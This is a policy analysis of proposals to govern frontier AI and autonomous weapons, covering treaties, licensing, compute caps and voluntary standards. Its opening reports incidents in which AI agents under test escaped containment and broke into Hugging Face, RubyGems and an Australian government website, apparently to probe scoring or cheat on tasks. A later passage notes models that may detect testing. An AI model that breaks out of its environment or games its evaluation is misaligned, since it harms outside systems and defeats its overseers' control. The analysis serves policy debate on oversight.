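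*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes this as an escape "to cheat on assigned tasks". METR concluded, slightly differently, that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than stealing the answers. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to seize power or cause damage for its own sake. More worryingly, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

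There were other cases:

- OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.
- Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the first three involved misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.
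- Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express.

The cases at Hugging Face and Anthropic happened during tests. A rule that only required companies to test models before release would not have prevented them, and might have led to more tests of the kind that went wrong. An effective rule would have to cover how companies contain and monitor their systems during development.

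Such a rule need not be international. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so American law can reach them. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and make developers liable. He would threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. His approach would be quicker, but hacking laws generally punish people who break in on purpose, and nobody appears to have told these agents to attack anyone. Making companies pay for the damage their agents do would avoid that problem.

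The Australian case is better evidence for a treaty. An American company's system entered a foreign government's website, and the public learned of it three months later. Australia cannot inspect OpenAI's test environments, and a victim with worse relations with Washington could not count on help from the American authorities. The case most directly supports a modest treaty requiring a government to tell another when an AI system from its territory has broken into the other's networks. It offers little evidence on whether states should cap the power of AI systems, because none of these incidents caused anything like the permanent disasters that would justify a cap.

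### What proponents would make binding

Calls to "control" AI vary greatly in what they would oblige anyone to do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a full draft treaty. Türk, the UN human rights chief, spoke on the subject to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 (UN transcript, Türk 2026, *HRC63*). Two weeks later, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched their own appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the Finnish president's website. Bengio and Amodei then spoke to the Security Council.

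| Proposal | What it would require | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Worldwide limits on AI, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 | International agreement |
| Türk | "Agreed red lines" and independent verification | Left open |
| Norway and Finland | Testing before release, independent evaluation, shared reports of serious incidents | Standards; states would "explore" a new institution |
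| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and a system for reporting them; promotion of AI that is safe by design | International agreements and licensing |
| Amodei | No use of AI to make biological weapons; verification of commitments; common tests and incident notification | A narrow agreement, plus standards |
| MIRI | A cap on the computing power used in training, control of AI chips, a ban on some research | Treaty |

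Press reports have made some of these calls sound firmer than they are. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that Türk warned about what would happen without "binding rules", but in the transcript he never uses the word "binding" about AI. He asks the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines". Governments could do that in a binding treaty or a non-binding political declaration.

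The red lines call was more demanding. Its signatories asked the UN to set up enforced global controls by the end of 2026, according to Briefly's *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*. They included Hinton, Bengio, two former presidents and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The employees' signatures show that some people inside the companies want binding limits, but they do not commit the companies. Transformer wrote at the time that the call was unlikely to change government policy, largely because the United States was opposed. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

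Norway and Finland attracted more governments by asking for less. Twenty-two leaders, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, signed at the launch, and by November 32 states and the Commission had signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but their requests are much weaker. For example, they ask companies for "mandatory" testing before release but ask no government to pass a law. They also do not ask for research to slow down.

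Their most ambitious idea is an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds, which they leave to be defined later. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would also prefer such a body within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports. He evidently had in mind the United States, which two days later, at the Security Council, opposed any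 global regulatory scheme.

Bengio more clearly favours treaties. He told the news agency AFP on 15 September that societies must govern AI "through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times). *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the Council for licences like those for nuclear power. Under a licensing system, developers would have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead, so the regulator would not have to prove that a system was dangerous. National authorities license nuclear reactors, however, so following that model would require a good deal of national law alongside any treaty.

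Amodei wants governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country can support. His example is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from developing such weapons by any means, so a ban that bound only states would add little. A duty on each state to make its AI developers test their models for the ability to help make these weapons, and block it, would be new. Rival governments might accept it, since none of them wants terrorists to have a pathogen. His other two proposals, on verification and common testing, could work through a treaty or voluntary standards.

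### A draft treaty with a limit on computing power

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft, with articles and numerical limits, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and submit to monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around twenty times the upper limit. The agreement would therefore prevent new training runs on that scale, but people could keep using existing models.

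The members would also have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a facility that inspectors could monitor. A university laboratory could own that many processors. The members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The draft includes the ban on research because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore eventually permit the systems it was meant to prevent. The ban is a logical response, but it would require governments to police what computer scientists study and publish. Many people who accept the argument about racing would refuse to go that far. The draft makes sense mainly to those who agree with MIRI that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it soon. Someone who thinks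 the risk is smaller would have more reason to prefer Bengio's licences, which would let development continue under conditions.

### What the developers stand to gain

Bengio acknowledged at the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to threaten humanity is also advertising the product's power. Regulation can also help OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can afford large compliance departments and a new competitor may not be able to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already begun work on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times. This could give them strong influence over any common standards governments adopt.

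Their proposals would also require relatively little change from them. Anthropic says it already tests every model for dangerous abilities in biology, so a rule requiring such tests would mostly make its competitors do the same. Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is reported to have asked the Council for a cap on computing power.

Altman proposed one principle that would hurt his own company if governments made it law. According to Xinhua, he said that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting that standard in July, when it needed more than a week to discover what its agents had done. But Altman asked governments for common standards and faster incident reporting, and left companies to apply the principle themselves.

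Delangue has different interests. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models openly, and he asked for more open-source AI and for companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This is a useful warning about badly designed safety rules, though strict licensing could damage his business. Bengio also has a stake. In September, the governments of Canada and Germany gave his non-profit, LawZero, 300 million Canadian dollars to develop AI that is safe by design, which he wants international agreements to promote.

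None of this makes the developers' warnings false, and METR's investigation supports the most serious claims about the July attack. The developers' interests matter more in choosing a remedy, because governments should expect companies to favour rules they already follow.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already written one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the European Union, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

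Parties must apply principles including privacy, equality, transparency and oversight throughout the life of an AI system. They must also assess and reduce the harm that AI may do, and provide remedies to people whose human rights it violates. For example, if a local authority used software to decide who received housing benefit, a party would have to make sure that anyone wrongly refused could challenge the decision.

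The duties are much weaker for the companies that build frontier AI. The convention covers public authorities and private firms acting for them, but lets each government decide how far other companies must comply. It exempts activities that protect national security, if they comply with international law. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's July tests might fall under that exception, since the agents broke into another company's systems, but the drafters evidently did not have escaped software in mind.

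Enforcement is also light. Parties report on what they have done, and the convention provides ways to settle disputes but no specific penalties. Lawyers at Bird & Bird expect this to limit its effect. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, makes the more serious criticism that the security exemption leaves out uses such as Israel's selection of targets in Gaza. He also argues that the convention is not especially binding because governments choose whether to join, though that is true of nearly every treaty.

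The convention enters into force three months after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, and any party can leave by notifying the organisation's secretary general. The United States and European governments signed it in 2024, which shows that they could agree on the text of an AI treaty when it exempted national security and let each state decide most of the duties of private companies. A treaty on frontier AI would lose most of its purpose if it made either concession.

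## The case against new binding rules

Governments that resist new binding rules on AI want different things. Türkiye rejects any treaty on autonomous weapons, while India mainly asks for more time. The United States is willing to continue talks on weapons in Geneva but refuses any global control of civilian AI. A draft that satisfied one of them might not win over the others.

### What the objecting governments want on weapons

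On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus, so no objecting government blocked it. The report contains the "elements of an instrument" that the Group's mandate called for, but creates no legal duties. The elements include a description of autonomous weapons and a statement that armed forces need control and human judgement to comply with the law. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the November review conference, governments disagreed about whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Their statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the session.

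Russia said humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It agrees that human control helps armies comply with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. In the same session, Russia also opposed new rules on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas because it considered existing law sufficient, so its objection to new rules on AI weapons probably has little to do with AI in particular.

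The United States asked for more work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should comply with it. It wanted governments to share information voluntarily about how they carry out their duties. It also proposed specialist subgroups, more meetings each year and a mandate lasting several years. The American delegate did not rule out a treaty and described the work needed to develop "an instrument", though an instrument need not be binding. But a long technical programme also postpones a decision on a treaty. In November the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

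India's objection is more conditional. It said that states live with "different security realities", and that any future framework should neither stigmatise new technology nor hinder legitimate research. India has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, though it did not name them. It wants the Group to keep deliberating and to give governments enough time to compare how they are applying the agreed elements at home.

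Türkiye objects to making the rules binding. A few hours before the Group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said the Group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument, according to a separate United Nations transcript. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and that its paragraphs on control add nothing to existing law.

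In a brief statement at the preparatory session, Israel stressed that the report leaves open the legal nature of any future instrument and said it was ready to continue the discussion. It did not argue against a treaty there.

### The United States on frontier AI

Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState, quotes him as saying that whoever wins in AI "wins", and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He would leave the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies to step in if necessary. His objection was part of a wider defence of national sovereignty, in which he also rejected the idea of a global government and promised to oppose global taxes, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens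 Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a fuller argument to the Security Council the next day. He said the United States had already acted to keep frontier AI safe, so there was no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", as Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports. The measures he listed were tests of new models with their developers, clearinghouses for security flaws, and guidance on which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He then told other governments to legislate for their own people, as Americans would for theirs. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him saying "a prosperous future will not be secured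 by a global regulator".

Kratsios had been making this case for a year. He rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", as Common Dreams reports. The official text of his speech there, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), begins with praise for Vice President JD Vance's attempt a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity".

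The American administration rejects an international body with authority over American companies, but it does not object to every international arrangement. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

### Existing law is enough

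The law of armed conflict uses general terms, so it doesn't need rewriting whenever an army buys a new weapon. The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to artillery and drones without mentioning either. If a commander cannot use an autonomous weapon within the existing rules, the law already forbids that use. Special rules might also weaken the general ones. A treaty that required testing for autonomous weapons, for example, could allow a government to argue that it had no such duty for other weapons.

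One difficulty is that existing law differs between states. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to examine whether the use of any new weapon would be unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls these reviews a legal duty "for many states". Türkiye reminded the Group that it has not joined the protocol, and neither have the United States, India or Israel. Customary law binds them to many of the same principles, but Türkiye would not accept that the report's wording reflects settled custom. Norway, a party to the protocol, must therefore review an autonomous drone before adopting it, while Türkiye could buy the same drone and deny any duty to review it.

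Governments also disagree about what the shared rules require. Brazil complained that the Group's final report did not recognise a prohibition it considers part of existing law, on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate or limit. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. A government that thinks the law is already clear should have little trouble restating it. Austria fears that states will otherwise develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

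The United States itself said that the Group had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of autonomous weapons, and on when states should review a modified system. This undermines the claim that existing law is enough, though governments could clarify the law without a treaty. The American proposal to exchange practice would help test that claim, because governments could compare how they would use the same weapon in the same town. A treaty would add little if they agreed, but if one army allowed an attack that another considered unlawful, it would be much harder to argue that the existing rules were sufficient.

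### Definitions will age badly

A treaty might take five years to negotiate and remain in force for fifty. If it defined autonomous weapons by a particular kind of sensor or software, engineers could soon build one that fell outside the definition. Broader wording might restrict air defences that almost nobody wants to ban. The United States said this problem was part of why the Group had gone so long without a definition.

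The Group responded by describing weapons by what they can do. Before the report was adopted, the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. A weapon's purpose and primary function make no difference, and the Group did not adopt proposals that relied on them. He also said that a particular formation of tanks picked out by officers counts as a specific group of targets, but that the description covers a weapon that is told to look for tanks and decides which ones to attack.

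This approach should last longer than a list of technologies, but it covers a lot. A drone with an autonomous mode that its operators never switch on would apparently count. That does little harm if states only have to test the drone, but it would matter much more if the treaty banned the whole category. A software update could also turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon, and states have not agreed on whether they must then review it again. But the United States now calls the description flexible and clear, so this objection is now much weaker for weapons.

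The argument remains strong for frontier AI, where better training methods would make a limit on computing power, such as MIRI's, less effective. The vocabulary is changing too. Trump announced in September that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Kratsios then used the new term for the systems American companies are building now. MIRI uses the same word for future systems that could kill everyone. If a treaty banned superintelligence without defining it, the White House and MIRI would disagree about whether it already existed.

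Drafters could put the numerical limits in an annex and let the parties revise it by vote. Each government would then be accepting limits it had not yet seen, which is close to the global control that Trump and Kratsios reject. Letting governments opt out of revisions would remove that problem, but rivals might soon be working under different limits.

### Autonomous weapons may spare civilians

If autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than the weapons they replace, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Russia told the preparatory meeting that such weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. It gave no figures, but the claim could be true. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas a machine can wait because its owner can accept losing it. An autonomous drone that loses its radio link might also steer away from a crowd, while a remotely piloted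 one would crash.

The available figures do not show whether using AI in weapons increases or reduces civilian deaths. CSIS's estimate of how much autonomous navigation helps drones measures hits on the intended target, not civilian deaths. Critics point to wars in which armies have used AI on a large scale. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, states that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with huge numbers of victims. But those systems help people choose targets, and a total number of deaths cannot show how many people would have died if the armies had used other methods.

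A proper comparison would need independent counts of the dead from strikes by autonomous and human-guided weapons on similar targets in similar places. For autonomous weapons that attack people directly, there would be few, if any, confirmed cases to study.

Even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians per strike, they could kill more overall. Suppose an army's guided missiles kill 100 civilians in 1,000 strikes, and an autonomous drone kills half as many per strike. If the drones are so cheap that the army launches 3,000 of them, 150 civilians die. A fair comparison would therefore have to count civilian deaths over a whole campaign.

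The precision argument is also a reason for Russia to accept some rules. If autonomous weapons are more accurate, their makers could easily meet a duty to show that they are reliable and predictable. Earlier versions of the Group's text mentioned both qualities, but the final report does not, which Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted. Good evidence that some autonomous weapons cause fewer civilian deaths would justify exempting those weapons and count heavily against a general ban, but it would not justify leaving inaccurate weapons unregulated.

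### Restraint binds the law-abiding and rewards cheats

A country at peace with its neighbours gives up little when it renounces a weapon, but one that expects to be invaded may give up its best defence and then find that the invader never joined the treaty or has secretly broken it. This is presumably part of what India means by different security realities. Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, told the preparatory meeting that a treaty was the "gold standard" but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant autonomous weapons stayed out.

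The CCW's rules partly address this concern, because a state that had accepted a protocol could still lawfully use the weapons against an enemy that had not. But this would help only if the state still had the weapons. The ICRC wants to ban developing certain weapons as well as using them, and an army that had obeyed such a ban for ten years would have none to deploy if war broke out. A protocol that prohibited only use would avoid this problem, though stockpiles would keep growing.

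Secret cheating is harder to deal with. How dangerous it is depends largely on whether inspectors could detect it, but also on which rule is broken. A state that wrongly trusted its enemy to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians would lose less militarily than one that wrongly trusted its enemy to have none.

Ukraine has more reason than most countries to fear limits that only one side obeys. Yet according to Antena 3, it was among the European and NATO-aligned states that supported or were open to a new protocol in November. That account is only a rough guide to positions, because it also lists several NATO members as opponents of a binding law. Still, if Ukraine was open to a protocol while at war with Russia, fear that an enemy will break the rules does not always lead a government to reject them.

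A treaty could reassure India by entering into force only after named military powers had ratified it, but any of those powers could then delay it indefinitely by not ratifying.

### Controls would hinder civilian research

The software that steers a delivery drone around a pylon can also steer a bomb. India worries that a treaty would make investors and universities avoid such technology, even for peaceful uses. Türkiye asked the Group to record that nothing in its report restricts legitimate research, development or industry, or requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Türkiye exports armed drones, so its interest is commercial as well as scientific.

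Careful drafting of a weapons treaty could answer most of this objection. The treaty could regulate the finished weapon but not the navigation software, and it could include India's wording on legitimate research almost unchanged. Türkiye's wish to protect source code is harder to accommodate if inspectors need to examine that code to learn what a weapon can do. Governments could omit such inspections, but they would have less assurance that others were complying.

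A treaty on frontier AI raises a different problem because many of its supporters want to control research. A treaty that exempted research would not cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Kratsios favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can build something without asking a regulator first, whereas Bengio's licences would require them to ask. A compromise could limit licensing to a few dangerous abilities, but the two men would still disagree about who should bear the burden when nobody knows how dangerous a new system is. Kratsios's approach exposes the public to the risk until somebody shows that there is a problem, while Bengio's makes the developer and the people its product would have helped wait.

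The disagreement might narrow if governments had better evidence about the danger. A serious accident during the development of a model would make it much easier to defend requiring permission in advance, while several years in which companies contained their systems without difficulty would strengthen Kratsios's case.

### A global regulator would concentrate power

A body that could stop any company in the world from training an AI model would have more power over the technology than any government has now. A group of states could take control of it and use safety as a pretext for holding back a rival. Citizens who disliked its decisions could not vote it out. These fears are reasonable regardless of Trump's language about globalists.

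Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered critics in September 2025 by calling it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into AI regulation, which he said would stay with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He was right about the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, neither of which can regulate anyone. His answer is less reassuring about the nuclear-style agency that Norway's prime minister has in mind, or the inspectors in MIRI's draft.

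A treaty could require each government to regulate its own developers and report serious incidents to the others, without creating such a body. Kratsios says that the American people's representatives should make American law. This kind of treaty could respect that principle, because the United States ordinarily needs the consent of two thirds of its Senate to ratify a treaty.

Leaving each country to make its own rules also concentrates power, because few governments can enforce theirs against the American companies that lead the field. France argued at the Security Council that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. According to Arab News, Sam Altman, whose company would benefit from going unregulated, told the same meeting that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San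 Francisco alone".

Other governments have some reason to doubt that American law will fill the gap. Republican members of Congress tried in 2025 to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to Common Dreams. The Senate rejected the plan, but a member of the House then introduced a bill for a temporary ban. Existing criminal law, on which Trump relies, mostly applies after someone has done harm.

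A global regulator might also protect the largest companies from competition. A licence fee of 20 million dollars a year would have little effect on a developer with revenue of 40 billion, but it could ruin a new competitor. Governments could avoid this by setting the threshold high enough to exempt smaller developers. The limit on unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft is low enough to cover university laboratories. That is a serious objection to the draft, but not to a treaty that applied only to the few companies able to train the most powerful models. Without a treaty, large companies could still write the rules, and some have already begun work on their own standards.

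### Whom a different text could win over

Among the states that object to binding rules on weapons, India seems the easiest to satisfy. Drafters could protect research and avoid condemning the technology as a whole, although India would probably still want China and Pakistan to join. The United States has asked for legal and technical work that could be completed, and its position might soften if that work produced rules its armed forces already follow. Israel has said too little about its reasons for anyone to know what would change its position.

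Türkiye rejects any binding instrument, so redrafting would not satisfy it. To accept one, it would have to conclude that it was safer with a treaty than without, perhaps because its enemies had acquired weapons it could not stop. Russia is unlikely to change its mind because of a better definition or new figures on accuracy. It sounds open to persuasion when it says that nobody has produced a convincing argument, but it also opposes new rules on ordinary explosive weapons.

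The American refusal to accept binding rules on frontier AI depends heavily on the American lead. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. A country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept limits. China, which is behind, told the Security Council that governments should keep improving their regulation and cross-border cooperation on AI, according to RMF24. If Chinese companies caught up, or a foreign AI system damaged an American hospital or power grid, Washington would start to see more use in limits on both countries, but by then China might be less willing to accept them.

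## The case for common standards without a treaty

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still test AI models in the same way, tell one another about accidents and publicly promise restraint. Some governments want to start with these steps and expect binding rules to follow, while others want these steps instead of binding rules. Both groups can sign the same text, so a signature is weak evidence of what a government will accept later.

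### Why begin with standards

If a treaty banned models that could help someone make a pathogen, inspectors would need an agreed test for that ability, but the companies that build frontier models currently design most of the safety tests themselves. Kumari, in *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*, reports that the UN's Scientific Panel says this leaves governments dependent on what developers choose to disclose. The Panel wants outsiders to carry out standardised assessments. It also warns that some models memorise benchmark questions and that more capable ones may notice when they are being tested. Test designers will therefore have to replace their tests often, which is easier if nobody has to amend a treaty each time. But the Panel compares AI with aviation and medicines, where outside checks are compulsory, so its comparison supports independent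 testing much better than it supports voluntary testing.

Governments may also need to agree on the danger before they can agree on a remedy. Drawing on experience with climate change, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. Climate scientists published their first joint UN assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted a climate treaty, though global emissions have risen considerably since. Pouget and colleagues add that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more closely tied to national strategy.

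Companies can also sign a political text, whereas a treaty normally binds only states, and governments that reject treaties may sign it too. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries including the United States and China called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, according to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Dawn reports that Kratsios had repeated his rejection of global governance there a day earlier. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement. It could sign this one because the text contained no concrete commitment to regulate anything, which is also why critics thought it too generic to protect the public.

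### What Guterres asked for at Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference he asked them only to "begin discussions" on a framework, dpa-AFX reports. A government could meet this weaker request by attending one meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

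UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists the main elements of the framework. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained the reasoning behind them in an interview with Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Suppose a bank in Barbados wants an American model to handle its customers' accounts.

With *common safety measures and standards*, the bank's regulator would know which risks a developer should have checked for and what safeguards to expect. Gill wants safeguards in different countries to be compatible and open to independent verification.

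Coordinated testing would make results comparable. If laboratories in London and Singapore both measured how readily a model helped hackers, they would use the same definition of help and similar tasks, so a regulator could rely on either result. Gill also wants common terminology, because two governments might otherwise count different things as a loss of control.

*Basic transparency* would include information about serious incidents and near misses. In a near miss, for example, engineers might stop an agent that has escaped its test environment before it reaches anyone else's computers. Developers have an obvious reason to keep such events quiet, but disclosing them could warn competitors of a fault before it harms anyone.

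*Independent evaluation and oversight* of frontier models is the most demanding element. Evaluators would need access to the model, preferably before its release, and someone would need the power to act on a bad result. "Oversight" could mean an international body that inspects companies, or one that only checks whether national regulators inspect them.

Gill added *national capacity* to test models and respond to accidents. Guterres has proposed a fund for this, aiming for about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the hosts' closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. A UN-supported network already has 27 centres in five regions, WAM (2026) reports. Local testing matters because models perform worse and may be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as Vukosi Marivate of the Scientific Panel said in Bridgetown. A model that refuses a dangerous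 request in English might answer it in Barbadian creole. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

According to Head Topics, Gill says the framework is a structure within which countries can build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. He told Goldberg that it would not be "uniform global regulation" because countries will make different choices. He also wants it to suit countries that only use models built elsewhere, since a badly deployed model can do harm even if it is far from the frontier. There is probably also a diplomatic reason, since the United States would have rejected a proposed treaty at once but was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown.

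Gill is right about the framework's legal form, but without a treaty the overseers have no obvious source of power. A company can turn an evaluator away unless a national law or a contract requires it to grant access. Mottley would use contracts to give Barbados the right to switch off any AI system it buys. She also thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power with OpenAI, though several countries buying together would have more.

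The next steps are the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, a summit in Switzerland in June, and a G20 summit in Manchester in December, which falls after Guterres's deadline.

### How the existing promises compare

Most of what Guterres wants already appears in some political text, but the texts have different members and cover different uses.

| Arrangement | Who joined | What it asks | What happens on breach |
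|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | Issued by Guterres and Mottley; state supporters not yet settled | A framework for managing AI risk within a year | No sanction |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Independent tests, incident reports, ways to interrupt models | No announced sanction |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, including the United States; not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training, ability to deactivate systems | No sanction |
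| REAIM summit text, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present; not the United States or China | Human responsibility, clear command, risk assessments | No sanction |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Contact about AI incidents, further talks | No announced sanction; either side can stop answering |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Not legally enforceable |

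The Paris Call is the most specific of these about frontier AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together on 9 November, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) details what they signed. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The signatories also want to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository, so that a regulator in any country could compare models without testing them.

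The American treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but attending does not by itself commit Washington to the text. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron has since suggested a penalty, arguing in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can enter markets. If the European Union wrote that into law, the standards would bind companies without a treaty, because a developer that refused outside evaluation could lose European customers.

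The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative. States that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, train its users to recognise its limits, test it throughout its life, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The February 2023 version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the version other governments endorsed in November.

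The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were meant to include more of the world, and at first they did. Around 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States did, Reuters reported. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The text asks for human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. It also asks governments to share information about their oversight where national security allows, an exception that lets a government comply while telling others almost nothing.

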